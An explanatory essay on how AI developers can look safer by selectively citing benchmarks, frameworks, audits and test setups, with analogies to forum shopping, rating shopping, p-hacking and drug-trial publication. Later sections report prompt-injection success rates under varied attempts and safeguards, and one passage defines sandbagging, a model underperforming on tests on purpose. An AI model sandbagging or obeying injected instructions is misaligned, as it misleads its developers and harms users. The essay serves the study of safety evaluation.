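# Selective citation of standards as a way for AI developers to appear safe

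## What is selective citation of standards?

An AI developer engages in selective citation of standards when it supports a claim of safety with only some of the available tests, policies, certificates and audits, chooses them partly for their results, and does not tell the reader. A developer here means a company that trains AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. "Standard" is used broadly for anything of this kind that a developer cites as evidence of safety, whether it comes from an outside body or from the developer itself. A selective report can mislead readers even if every statement in it is true.

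### The standards and who picks them

The most familiar standard is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems. A safety benchmark measures how prone a system is to unsafe behaviour, such as producing hate speech or misinformation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks that people have already identified and defined.

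A safety framework is a policy in which a developer names the dangerous capabilities it will watch for, sets thresholds, and commits to safeguards at each threshold. Developers write these policies themselves. They began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the contents as tests and safeguards that developers "intend to implement", so a framework alone doesn't show that they are in place.

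Management-system standards apply to the organisation, not the model. They set out how a company should assign responsibility, assess risks and keep records, and an outside body can certify that it does. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. An audit is an examination by someone else, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term for assessment of a company's safety and security practices by a third party, meaning one independent of the developer. A developer's test of its own model is a first-party evaluation.

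All of this reaches the public through release reports, which are whatever a developer publishes about a model at launch. They include the announcement, technical reports, model cards and system cards. A model card is a standard summary of a model's performance and limits, a format that researchers at Google proposed in 2019. A system card covers safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house, chose which configuration to test based on context, and assessed the most serious risks under two frameworks of its own.

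The developer mostly decides what goes into a model card. Laws in the European Union and California require the makers of the largest models to disclose safety risks, but Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the risk sections of standard model-card templates remain optional. They examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and found that the amount of safety language in a card depended on which company had made the model, and hardly at all on how many people used it.

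The evidence developers publish may also differ from the evidence they rely on. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes the benchmarks in release announcements as "a curated subset" of what a company runs internally, though the study left out model cards and looked at how companies advertise capability. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers limited evidence about safety, from interviews with only five people who build safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said they based their own safety decisions on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), not on published benchmarks. One interviewee thought that companies often publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign".

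### Three conditions

For a citation to count as selective, three things have to hold:

1. Several standards were available, so the developer had a choice.
2. The known or expected result influenced that choice.
3. The developer did not tell the reader.

With hundreds of benchmarks available, a developer nearly always has a choice of which to cite. It is much harder to establish that expected results influenced the choice, because a report shows which tests the developer chose but not why. A developer that knows how its previous model did on a test can avoid that test without running it again. If, however, a developer reports that it ran nine tests, considers four valid, and dropped the other five for stated reasons, the reader can see the choice and argue with it, even if the developer chose badly or in its own favour.

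Selective citation can mislead readers even when no one intends it to. Suppose a model passes six of ten equally good safety tests, and the release report shows only five, all passes. The reader sees a 100% pass rate, but the full rate is 60%. This 40-point gap is the selection effect. It is the same size whether an executive picked those five tests because they were flattering or the team simply had them up and running, though only the executive's choice is a strategy.

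Selective citation can fall between accident and strategy when people look harder at results that disappoint them, which is probably common. In February 2026, OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* why it had stopped reporting a coding benchmark that it had itself published, and whose subject matter feeds into its safety framework. Its staff had audited 138 problems that one of its models did not reliably solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Starting with the failures is sensible, but it finds tests that reject right answers and tends to miss tests that accept wrong ones, since those are among the problems the model passed. This bias can arise without anyone intending it. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), a critique of how AI companies present their results, likewise writes that exaggerated claims are "not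 necessarily the result of deliberate deception", because it is hard to know how well a model performs.

Selective citation is easy to confuse with some related problems. Fabrication involves false numbers, whereas a selective report can consist entirely of correct ones. Training on test content makes the score itself unreliable, before anyone decides whether to cite it. OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some of the benchmark's tasks. In what researchers call sandbagging, a model underperforms on a test on purpose, so the distortion comes from the model and may mislead the developer too. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging.

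The concept most similar to selective citation is safetywashing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) uses the term for presenting capability gains as safety gains, which is possible because many safety benchmarks track general capability. The problem in safetywashing is what the benchmark measures, so a developer could publish every safety score it has and still be safetywashing if the scores rose only because the model became more capable.

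### From ethics shopping to fairness hacking

The complaint predates most of today's safety benchmarks. In 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, warned that a patchwork of rules could lead to "ethics shopping". In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) used the same phrase and asked, among other things, that anyone adopting an ethical framework be able to justify choosing some values over others.

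The lasting definition of "ethics shopping" comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi's *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019). It means choosing, adapting or revising principles to justify existing behaviour after the fact, instead of changing the behaviour to meet a public standard. More than 70 sets of recommendations on AI ethics had appeared in two years, and Floridi feared a "market of principles and values" where companies shop for the ones that suit them. He distinguished ethics shopping from "bluewashing", which means making misleading claims or taking superficial measures to look more ethical than one is, but noted that the two work well together, since a company can choose convenient principles and then advertise them. As a remedy he proposed one clear, public, widely accepted standard, and he thought the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines came closest (he belonged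 to the group that wrote them).

Floridi also conceded that much of the variety on this market was a matter of wording. Ways of measuring, however, can truly disagree. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) showed this for tests of whether an algorithm discriminates. The term is modelled on p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the one that comes out statistically significant. The paper distinguishes two kinds. In intra-metric fairness hacking, the analyst keeps one measure of fairness and adds or removes attributes such as age, sex or race until the wanted answer appears. Standard corrections for multiple testing help against this. In inter-metric fairness hacking, the analyst keeps the attribute and switches the measure. No correction for chance will fix this, because the measures don't disagree by chance. A known theorem shows that several common measures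 of fairness cannot in general all be satisfied at once.

Meding and Hagendorff's main example is COMPAS, a tool for assessing how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white ones to have received a medium or high risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that any given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true. Because the groups had different overall rates of reoffending, a score that meant the same thing for both would more or less inevitably produce the disparity ProPublica found. Meding and Hagendorff call this arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, though they add that they cannot say either side did it intentionally. Outsiders can see which measure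 each side used without knowing why it was chosen.

Machine-learning researchers have since named many more of these habits. One catalogue lists 44 "questionable research practices", meaning bad practices short of fraud. They include choosing easier benchmarks, choosing weak rivals for comparison, picking the best prompting strategy after the fact, and not publishing negative results. The catalogue marks many of the 44 as plausibly accidental, including the choice of easier benchmarks, and does not estimate how often any of them occur.

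### The points of choice

A developer preparing a release makes a series of choices, and each one can tilt the result. They come in roughly this order.

The framework comes before any test because it defines what counts as a danger and how much of it is too much. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the advocacy group Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, found that published frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. Without a number, someone has to decide which results would cross the line, and may well do so after seeing the results.

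In the recent commercial releases that *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covers, developers that assessed bias at all used accuracy on BBQ, a question-answering test of social bias, either as their only bias measure or as one of two. There can be a legitimate reason for this, since a test that everybody reports makes comparison easier. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) goes further, treating a benchmark that at least two developers cite as important evidence and "not a one-off pick". But developers might converge on a test because it is informative or because it is easy to do well on, and popularity alone does not show which.

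Developers can also be selective about the metric and the statistics behind it. Chan describes a trial in which OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helps people plan a biological weapon. OpenAI split the job into five stages, applied a statistical correction suited to five unrelated questions, and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan argues that the stages were parts of a single task, and that adding them together does give a significant effect. If Chan is right, the result was reassuring only because of how OpenAI analyzed it.

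The test setup includes the prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and safeguards in force. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the outside tester Vals AI, gives an example. Because Fable 5.1 often refuses tasks that come near cybersecurity, Vals AI ran it with two other Claude models as fallbacks. The score on one benchmark was 22.90%, but it fell to 10.69% when tasks that used a fallback were counted as failures. Vals AI published both figures, though a report that gave only one would also have been accurate.

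Developers can also appear safer by choosing which version of a model to test. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable 5.1, which has stronger safeguards, to see what ordinary users get, and it states which version it tested. A less careful developer could test the version with stronger safeguards for dangerous abilities and the other version for needless refusals, and look good on both tests.

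The developer then needs results to compare its own with. In 2024 Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, using OpenAI's figures. The newer GPT-4 Turbo, already out by then, beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both. Chan did not find the choice unreasonable, since OpenAI had published those figures at GPT-4's release. Anthropic's 2026 system card still takes most figures for rival models from published results and public leaderboards.

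Finally, developers can be selective in the headline scores they advertise. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it advertised a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, using a prompt that had the model reason step by step. The rival scores beside it came from tests without such a prompt. Chan reports that GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the same conditions as its rivals. OpenAI mentioned GPT-4o's prompt in the caption, but not that the other models were tested without one.

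### Five cases

*A developer drops a benchmark that every model now passes.* If a pass is good news, then dropping the test removes good news, and the developer gains nothing by it. Tests for dangerous abilities work the other way round. There a top score means the model can do the dangerous thing, so quietly retiring the test because "all models max it out" takes a warning off the page. Openness settles most such cases. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified when the best score stood at 80.9%, so not because every model passed, and it published its reasons and urged other developers to do the same. That is not selective citation, whatever one thinks of the reasons. (The replacement that it recommended turned out to have its own troubles: OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.)

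A developer might run only one test and report the result. This is innocent if the team only had time for that test or always runs it. If the team chose the test because earlier models had done well on it, and didn't disclose that, all three conditions hold even though it suppressed no results. From the outside, the two cases look the same.

*A developer reports everything and headlines the good results.* For someone who reads the whole system card, this is not selective citation. But most people read the announcement instead, which is also a release report. If the announcement bases a safety claim on the good results and doesn't mention the others, it meets the definition, even if it links to a complete system card. A summary can avoid this fairly easily. For example, Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.1 states that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models.

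A developer might cite a process certificate, which covers how a company manages risk, as evidence about a particular model. This is weak evidence of how the model behaves, even when the developer has nothing to hide. The mistake about relevance is also selective citation if the developer had test results for the model, did not like them, and cited the certificate instead.

*A developer moves a threshold after seeing the results.* The old and new thresholds are two standards, and the developer chooses between them knowing the result under each. If it does so silently, this is about as clear a case of selective citation as the definition allows. If it announces the change and gives the old threshold, the result and the reason, readers know about the choice and can only dispute whether the new threshold is a good one.

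Discounting a test after seeing its result comes close to selective citation. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic did not change the threshold but called the result inconclusive, saying that the test seemed saturated (so easy that it could not distinguish between strong models) and used simulated targets instead of people. It published all of this, so the case does not meet the third condition and is not selective citation. A sceptic would still want to know whether Anthropic had judged the test saturated before it saw the score.

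## What can forum shopping and p-hacking teach about it?

People were choosing favourable judges of their own work long before AI developers published safety tests, and researchers have studied the habit in lawsuits, credit ratings, psychology experiments and drug trials. Each of these resembles selective citation in some respects and differs from it in others.

### Courts

In law, forum shopping means choosing the court that offers the best odds of winning. *Court Competition for Patent Cases*, a law-review article, traces worries about it in the US patent system back more than forty years. A patent owner can often sue in any of several federal district courts, which apply the same patent law but have different judges and procedures.

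For a few years, the favourite court for patent plaintiffs was in Waco, Texas, where one judge, Alan Albright, heard every patent case. No law requires federal courts to assign cases at random, so anyone who files in a division with a single judge can be sure who will hear the case (Troutman Pepper, 2022). Anderson and Gugliuzza's *Federal Judge Seeks Patent Cases* describes how Albright advertised his courtroom to patent lawyers through presentations, comments to the media, procedures and rulings. The advertising attracted cases to the Western District of Texas, which includes Waco. In 2018 the district received 3% of the country's new patent cases. By 2021 its share was 24%, almost all of it before Albright, according to Goodwin's *Chief Judge of Western District of Texas Changes Waco Patent Case Assignment* (2022), a law firm's summary of the filing data.

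In July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that new Waco patent cases be shared among 12 judges. Random assignment would have given each judge about 8% of them, but Goodwin's *The Impact of New Patent Litigation Assignments* (2023) found that Albright still got between 36% and 65% every month for the first seven months. The order reduced plaintiffs' ability to choose their judge but didn't end it.

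Albright's part in this is called forum selling. *Forum Selling*, by Klerman and Reilly, argues that some judges want more cases, for prestige, to benefit the local area or to win re-election. Since the plaintiff picks the court, those judges have a reason to make their rules friendlier to plaintiffs. A few such judges are enough to have a large effect, because plaintiffs bring their cases to them. Klerman and Reilly's example is the neighbouring Eastern District of Texas, which drew more than 36% of the country's patent cases in 2015, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *EDTX's Resurgence as the Top Patent Hot Spot*. Judges need not gain financially from the extra cases. Federal district judges have life tenure and fixed salaries, and *Why Do Judges Compete for Cases?* (Gugliuzza and Anderson, 2025) treats it as a puzzle that they seek out extra work at all.

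People who build benchmarks also want others to use them, so they might be similarly tempted to design tests that developers like. This is conjecture, and the temptation would have a limit, since a benchmark that every model passes soon stops being useful. The temptation should be stronger for auditors and certifiers, because the developer pays them.

### International bodies

Governments can shop among international organisations when several deal with the same issue. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) lists ways to do this: move the issue to another body, abandon a body, create a new one, or work across several and set them competing. In the long dispute over intellectual property in trade, developed countries resisted a UN trade body's attempts to deal with the issue and pushed it to the World Intellectual Property Organization, then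 to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. Powerful countries are better at this, and the United States has led most of the successful attempts.

Some motives for forum shopping are familiar from public relations. For example, a government can satisfy its critics at home by taking an issue to a body that has no power to act on it. But Cihon and colleagues argue that forum shopping "may help or hinder" the governance of AI, and they use autonomous weapons to show how it could help. UN talks on these weapons had moved slowly, and frustrated activists threatened to take the issue elsewhere, as campaigners against landmines had done before they won a treaty banning them. Such a move could speed up progress, but it could also set off more forum shopping and end in a weak agreement that nobody carries out. Cihon and colleagues don't settle whether forum shopping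 would help or hinder overall.

Cihon and colleagues also think it plausible that AI companies gain influence by taking part in some venues and staying out of others. Leading firms had joined an expert group at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority.

If forum shopping can help, leaving a forum is not suspicious in itself, because the forum may be a bad one. Nor is it suspicious in itself for a developer to drop a benchmark, as OpenAI did when it found broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It helps to ask whether the new venue is stricter or looser than the old one. The landmine campaigners left to get a stricter rule, while a government that moves an issue to a powerless body wants a looser one.

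### Credit ratings

A company that issues bonds usually pays a rating agency to grade how likely they are to be repaid, and the company chooses which agencies to ask. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), by the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, models this market. Its main result is that published ratings can be too high even when every agency is honest.

In the model, each agency's rating is the bond's true quality plus a random error, which is as likely to lower the rating as to raise it. The issuer looks at several ratings and publishes only the best. Suppose the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one notch (one step on the rating scale). The better of two ratings is then about 0.56 notches too high on average, the best of three 0.85 and the best of five 1.16. So more competition among honest agencies makes published ratings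 more inflated.

Issuers also gain more from shopping for a rating when agencies make larger errors. Agencies mostly agree about simple bonds but disagree more about complicated ones, so the best rating of a complicated bond is further above the truth. AI safety seems more like the complicated bond, because different tests of honesty or bias can give quite different results for the same model. A developer that wants a flattering result therefore has more to choose from.

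He, Qian and Strahan (2016), in *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?*, looked for this pattern in mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors out of a pool of home loans. Issuers sell them in slices, called tranches, that carry different amounts of risk. If issuers hide bad ratings, tranches with only one published rating should do worse than their rating suggests. Losses were higher on tranches with one rating than on those with several, among tranches rated below AAA, the top grade. The yields that buyers initially demanded also predicted later losses on the single-rating tranches, but not on the others, so buyers seem to have known something that the ratings left out. The study inferred hidden ratings from the losses and yields, without observing any. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) is consistent with that inference, since tranches with one rater were more likely to be downgraded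 among the structured securities it covers.

Among AAA securities, by contrast, 93% had two or three AAA ratings, and the ratings agreed 97% of the time. He and colleagues suspect that agencies were catering to investors who could buy only tranches with several AAA ratings. A second opinion is much less informative if both raters are under the same pressure.

Readers can partly defend themselves. Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, found that issuers of corporate bonds often delayed less favourable ratings until after the sale. Investors allowed for the bias by demanding higher yields on bonds whose ratings were too generous.

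### P-hacking

Psychologists make many small decisions when analyzing an experiment, and can often make them after seeing the data. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that this freedom can make even an impossible claim look proven. The paper reported that 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and that hearing the Beatles made students nearly a year and a half younger. The p-value was 0.040, meaning that if the song had no effect, there would be a 4% chance of a difference at least that large. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

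Every number in the report was true, but it left out that the experiment had involved 34 students and a third song. The researchers had checked the results after every ten or so participants and had not decided in advance when to stop. They had also asked participants roughly a dozen other questions, including the square root of 100, and used only one of the answers, the father's age, to adjust the comparison. Without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33, which is not evidence of an effect.

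Simmons and colleagues then measured how often such freedom produces a false discovery. They simulated 15,000 experiments in which all the data came from the same distribution, so there was no real effect to find. A researcher who plans one analysis and sticks to it gets a significant result 5% of the time. The table gives the rate for a researcher who tries the alternatives and reports any that gives a significant result.

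| What the researcher leaves open | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Which of two outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 participants per group after a first look | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| Outcome and sample size | 14.4% |
| Outcome, sample size and gender | 30.9% |
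| All four | 60.7% |

No single choice gets the false-positive rate above 13%, but combining them raises it to 61%. Three ways of measuring the outcome, two stopping points, three ways of handling gender and four ways of comparing the conditions make up to 72 different analyses. If these were independent, at least one would come out significant about 97% of the time. The rate is lower than that because the analyses all use much the same data, so their results overlap heavily.

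Simmons and colleagues don't think researchers do this to deceive. In about 30 articles that measured reaction times, they found different rules for discarding answers as "too fast", including cutoffs of 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds. None of these is clearly wrong, so a researcher who hopes for a certain result can pick the rule that produces it and sincerely believe it was the right one.

The same team later argued in *Psychology's Renaissance* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2018) that this is a bigger problem in psychology than unpublished studies. In their view, researchers seldom give up on a study when the first analysis fails, and instead keep trying analyses until one works. As a result, some failed studies go unreported, but so do a great many failed analyses of published studies. In a survey they cite, about 65% of psychologists admitted to leaving out an outcome they had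 measured.

Machine learning offers similar freedom to choose among results. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) points to researchers who try many ideas on a benchmark and publish the most promising. It also compares p-hacking with the search for good hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training a model. Safety tests have settings too. A developer that could use any of three prompts, two limits on attempts, three scoring rules and four subsets of tasks has 72 possible scores to choose from.

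### Drug trials

Psychologists had to simulate the effect of selection because nobody recorded which analyses researchers had tried. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does have such a record for new drugs, because a company that wants approval must register its trials with the agency, specify in advance how it will analyse them, and hand over the results and the raw data.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these files with the medical journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive. The journals included 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive.

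The gap comes partly from trials that were never published and partly from trials that were published as more positive than the FDA had judged them. All but one of the 38 positive trials were published. Of the 36 that the FDA judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 3 were published in line with the FDA's judgement, and 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues considered positive. Those 11 articles put a favourable result where the planned main outcome should have been, and nine of them omitted the planned outcome altogether. If the journals had described every published trial as the FDA did, 37 of 51 (73%) would have been positive. Unpublished trials therefore account for about half of the gap, and relabelled ones for the other half. The counterparts in AI are leaving out a whole benchmark and changing how a benchmark is scored.

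Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the unpublished trials or journals had turned them down. They also found that selective reporting had exaggerated a real benefit, since the drugs beat placebo by 0.41 standard deviations in the journals but by 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's files. The FDA had the failed trials on file when it approved the 12 drugs. By the same reasoning, evidence that a developer cited its tests selectively would show that its model is probably less safe than it looks, but not that the model is dangerous.

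A follow-up study, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), checked four newer antidepressants. Journals had reported 7 of 15 negative trials (47%) in line with the FDA's view, up from 11% for the older drugs. Published results exaggerated the benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10. In the meantime, new rules had required researchers to register clinical trials publicly and report their results. The study is too small to show that the rules caused the improvement, but it suggests that selective reporting can decline.

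### How well the comparisons fit AI

The five practices differ in who chooses and what happens to the options that they reject.

| | Forum shopping in court | Rating shopping | P-hacking | Selective publication of trials | Selective citation in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | The plaintiff | The issuer | The researcher | The drug company, the journal or both | The developer |
| From what? | Courts that could hear the case | A few rating agencies | Analyses of the same data | Finished trials and the outcomes in them | Benchmarks, test setups, frameworks, certificates and audits |
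| What does the chooser know beforehand? | The judge's record and the local rules | In the model, the ratings | The results | The results | Earlier models' scores, or the new results |
| Does the verdict bind? | Yes, subject to appeal | No, but some investors cannot buy without it | No | The regulator's decision does; an article does not | A benchmark score does not |
| Who can see the unused options? | Anyone can see the other courts | The issuer, and each agency its own rating | The researcher | The regulator | Usually only the developer |

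Forum shopping is the least similar of these comparisons, although it is probably the first that comes to mind. A plaintiff has to choose a court before the ruling and then accept the result. Someone who sues in Waco and loses cannot normally bring the same claim again in Delaware and keep quiet about Waco. A developer with a bad benchmark score can run a different benchmark and report only that one, because the first score isn't binding. A defendant can also ask to move the case and can appeal, whereas no opponent takes part when a developer writes a release report. Finally, the plaintiff's choice of court is public. Goodwin could count the cases in Waco because filings are public, and a judgment states which court gave it. Forum shopping may be unfair to the defendant, but it doesn't meet one of the conditions for selective citation, that the choice is hidden from the reader.

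The analogy with forum shopping fits a developer that chooses a test by reputation. A team that runs a single benchmark because earlier models did well on it is much like a plaintiff who chooses a court after researching the judge. Safety frameworks are a little more like courts than benchmarks are, because they contain commitments, but a developer can rewrite its own framework, while a plaintiff can't rewrite a court's rules.

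Rating shopping is a closer analogy, because the issuer can see a rating privately before deciding whether to publish it. But its mathematics only partly applies to safety tests. Rating agencies all estimate the same thing, the risk that a bond won't be repaid, so the best rating is the one whose error most favors the issuer. The same reasoning applies to the best of ten runs of one safety test. But a test for bias and a test for help with cyberattacks measure different things, so a developer that reports only the first leaves out a whole subject, and averaging more tests would not fix that.

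Investors also have defences that readers of a system card lack. They can demand a higher yield when they are suspicious, and anyone can eventually check the ratings against which bonds defaulted. Someone who doubts a safety claim can refuse to use the product, but no price adjusts to reflect a slight doubt. The worst harms that safety tests look for are rare or have never happened, so there is little to check the scores against.

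P-hacking has a precise meaning because a hypothesis test has a stated error rate. The researcher commits to at most a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none, and p-hacking raises that chance by a measurable amount. Most safety claims are scores, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refused, with no stated error rate for selection to inflate. Bell and Kampman were still urging machine-learning researchers to use hypothesis tests more widely in 2021. The 61% therefore doesn't show that most safety claims are false, but in safety claims too, a few small freedoms can multiply into a large one.

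Even when a developer does run a hypothesis test, its incentive is often the opposite of a psychologist's. A psychologist usually wants a significant result, but a developer that tests whether its model helps people to plan a biological weapon, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would rather not find one. Suppose that a model does help, and that a trial is just large enough to detect this half the time. A developer that ran three independent trials would get at least one reassuring result 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a single trial, and could publish only that result.

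The usual protections against p-hacking can backfire in trials for dangerous abilities. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, a stricter threshold of 0.01 cut the false-positive rate for all four choices combined from 61% to 21.5%. The same strictness would make a real danger easier to miss. Chan made this kind of complaint about the statistical correction in the GPT-4 trial.

Selective publication is the best match for what happens to the evidence, since whole tests can go unreported and others can be reported in a way that changes their meaning. But Turner and colleagues studied whether drugs work, not whether they do harm, and bias in reports of harm could be larger or smaller. The bigger difference is that a regulator, the FDA, held the full record of the drug trials, without which Turner and colleagues could not have compared 94% with 51%. Usually nobody outside an AI developer has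 the full record of its tests, so an outsider can work out the first figure for a model but not the second.

Even someone with a developer's complete logs would have to decide which runs count as results before working out how many the developer had left out. Drug trials are easier to count because each is a large, separate event with a planned main outcome, and Turner and colleagues had only 74 to count for 12 drugs. A developer may run one benchmark on dozens of unfinished versions of a model, with different prompts, as part of ordinary work.

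## How much can the choice of test change how safe a system looks?

The choice of which tests to report matters because different tests often give different answers about how safe a system is. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it reported in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* that the model had achieved the best scores of any so far on the company's automated behavioral audit, which runs Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. In the model's system card, Anthropic also reports tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent that could run code or operate a computer. With the usual product safeguards off, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

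Both results can be true, because the audit covers many kinds of behaviour and a model can do well overall but badly on one of them. Opus 5.5 also helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate of the models compared, and a model that helps with such work more often may well help attackers more often too.

Even tests of nearly the same behavior can rank models differently. Anthropic measured how often Claude Mythos 5.1 and the older Claude Opus 5 refused malicious requests, first as coding agents and then while operating a computer. In the coding test, which ran 61 malicious prompts ten times each, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time and Opus 5 83.6%. In the computer-use test, which had 112 malicious tasks, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of the time and Opus 5 93.75%. Chance may explain part of these gaps, since neither test is large. But a developer that published only one of the tests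 could make either model look about seven or eight percentage points better than the other at refusing malicious requests.

### How many tries does the attacker get?

Many safety tests measure how often an attack succeeds, which depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attack that works 1% of the time on a single try has about a 10% chance of working at least once in ten tries and a 63% chance in 100, so a developer could truthfully report either 1% or 63% for the same system.

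In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports results from a prompt injection test for several different numbers of attempts. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will obey them. The security firm Gray Swan built the test from 1,804 attacks that people devised in public competitions.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
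|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Fable 5.1 is the most robust of the three models at every number of attempts. But someone careless or trying to mislead could compare its rate for ten attempts (0.7%) with Fable 5's rate for one (0.6%), which would make Fable 5.1 look slightly worse.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones usually aren't. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Independent attempts would have given about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. A likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks work 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is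 still 1%, but 100 attempts succeed in 43% of scenarios instead of 63%. The formula can also underestimate the success rate, because an attacker who learns from failed attempts will do better than one who tries at random.

Developers can also choose whether to count successful attempts or scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Gray Swan makes an automated attacker called Shade, which trains on a set of scenarios until it gets good at exploiting them. Anthropic reports results from 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, both for an older version of Shade and for a stronger one that had trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the results for Opus 5 when it could reason before answering. The safeguards here are probes, which inspect what the agent reads before it acts.

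| Attacker | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | On | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Older | Off | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Stronger | On | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Stronger | Off | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |

The same model's failure rate on the same 40 scenarios ranges from 0.39% to 100%, depending on how it is tested. Every figure in the table is correct, and Anthropic published them all. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker more powerful than a realistic one, but plans to use it as its main coding test from now on.

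Switching attackers also changed which model looked safer. With probes off, the older attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5, while the stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5.

The kind of task also matters, as the news site VentureBeat found in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards, so a release report that covered only coding would have shown a perfect score. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

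The number of attempts a test should allow depends on who is attacking and how. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to break into, and that repeated attempts make them easier to catch. However, an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes with little more effort than sending it to one. Because the right number varies, developers have good reason to report results for several, but this also makes it easier to defend reporting only the one that makes a system look safest.

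### Safeguards on or off

A developer can test a model by itself or the whole product, which may include filters and monitors. This choice can affect the results more than which model is tested. In a test of agents that browse the web, Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 13.8% against Sonnet 4.5. With improved safeguards, the rates fell to 1.4% and 1.9%. Sonnet 4.5 with safeguards therefore looks much safer than Opus 4.5 without them, although Opus 4.5 is the more robust model.

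The difference was even larger for Claude Opus 4.8. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards cut the success rate of hijacking attempts from 31.5% to 0.5%.

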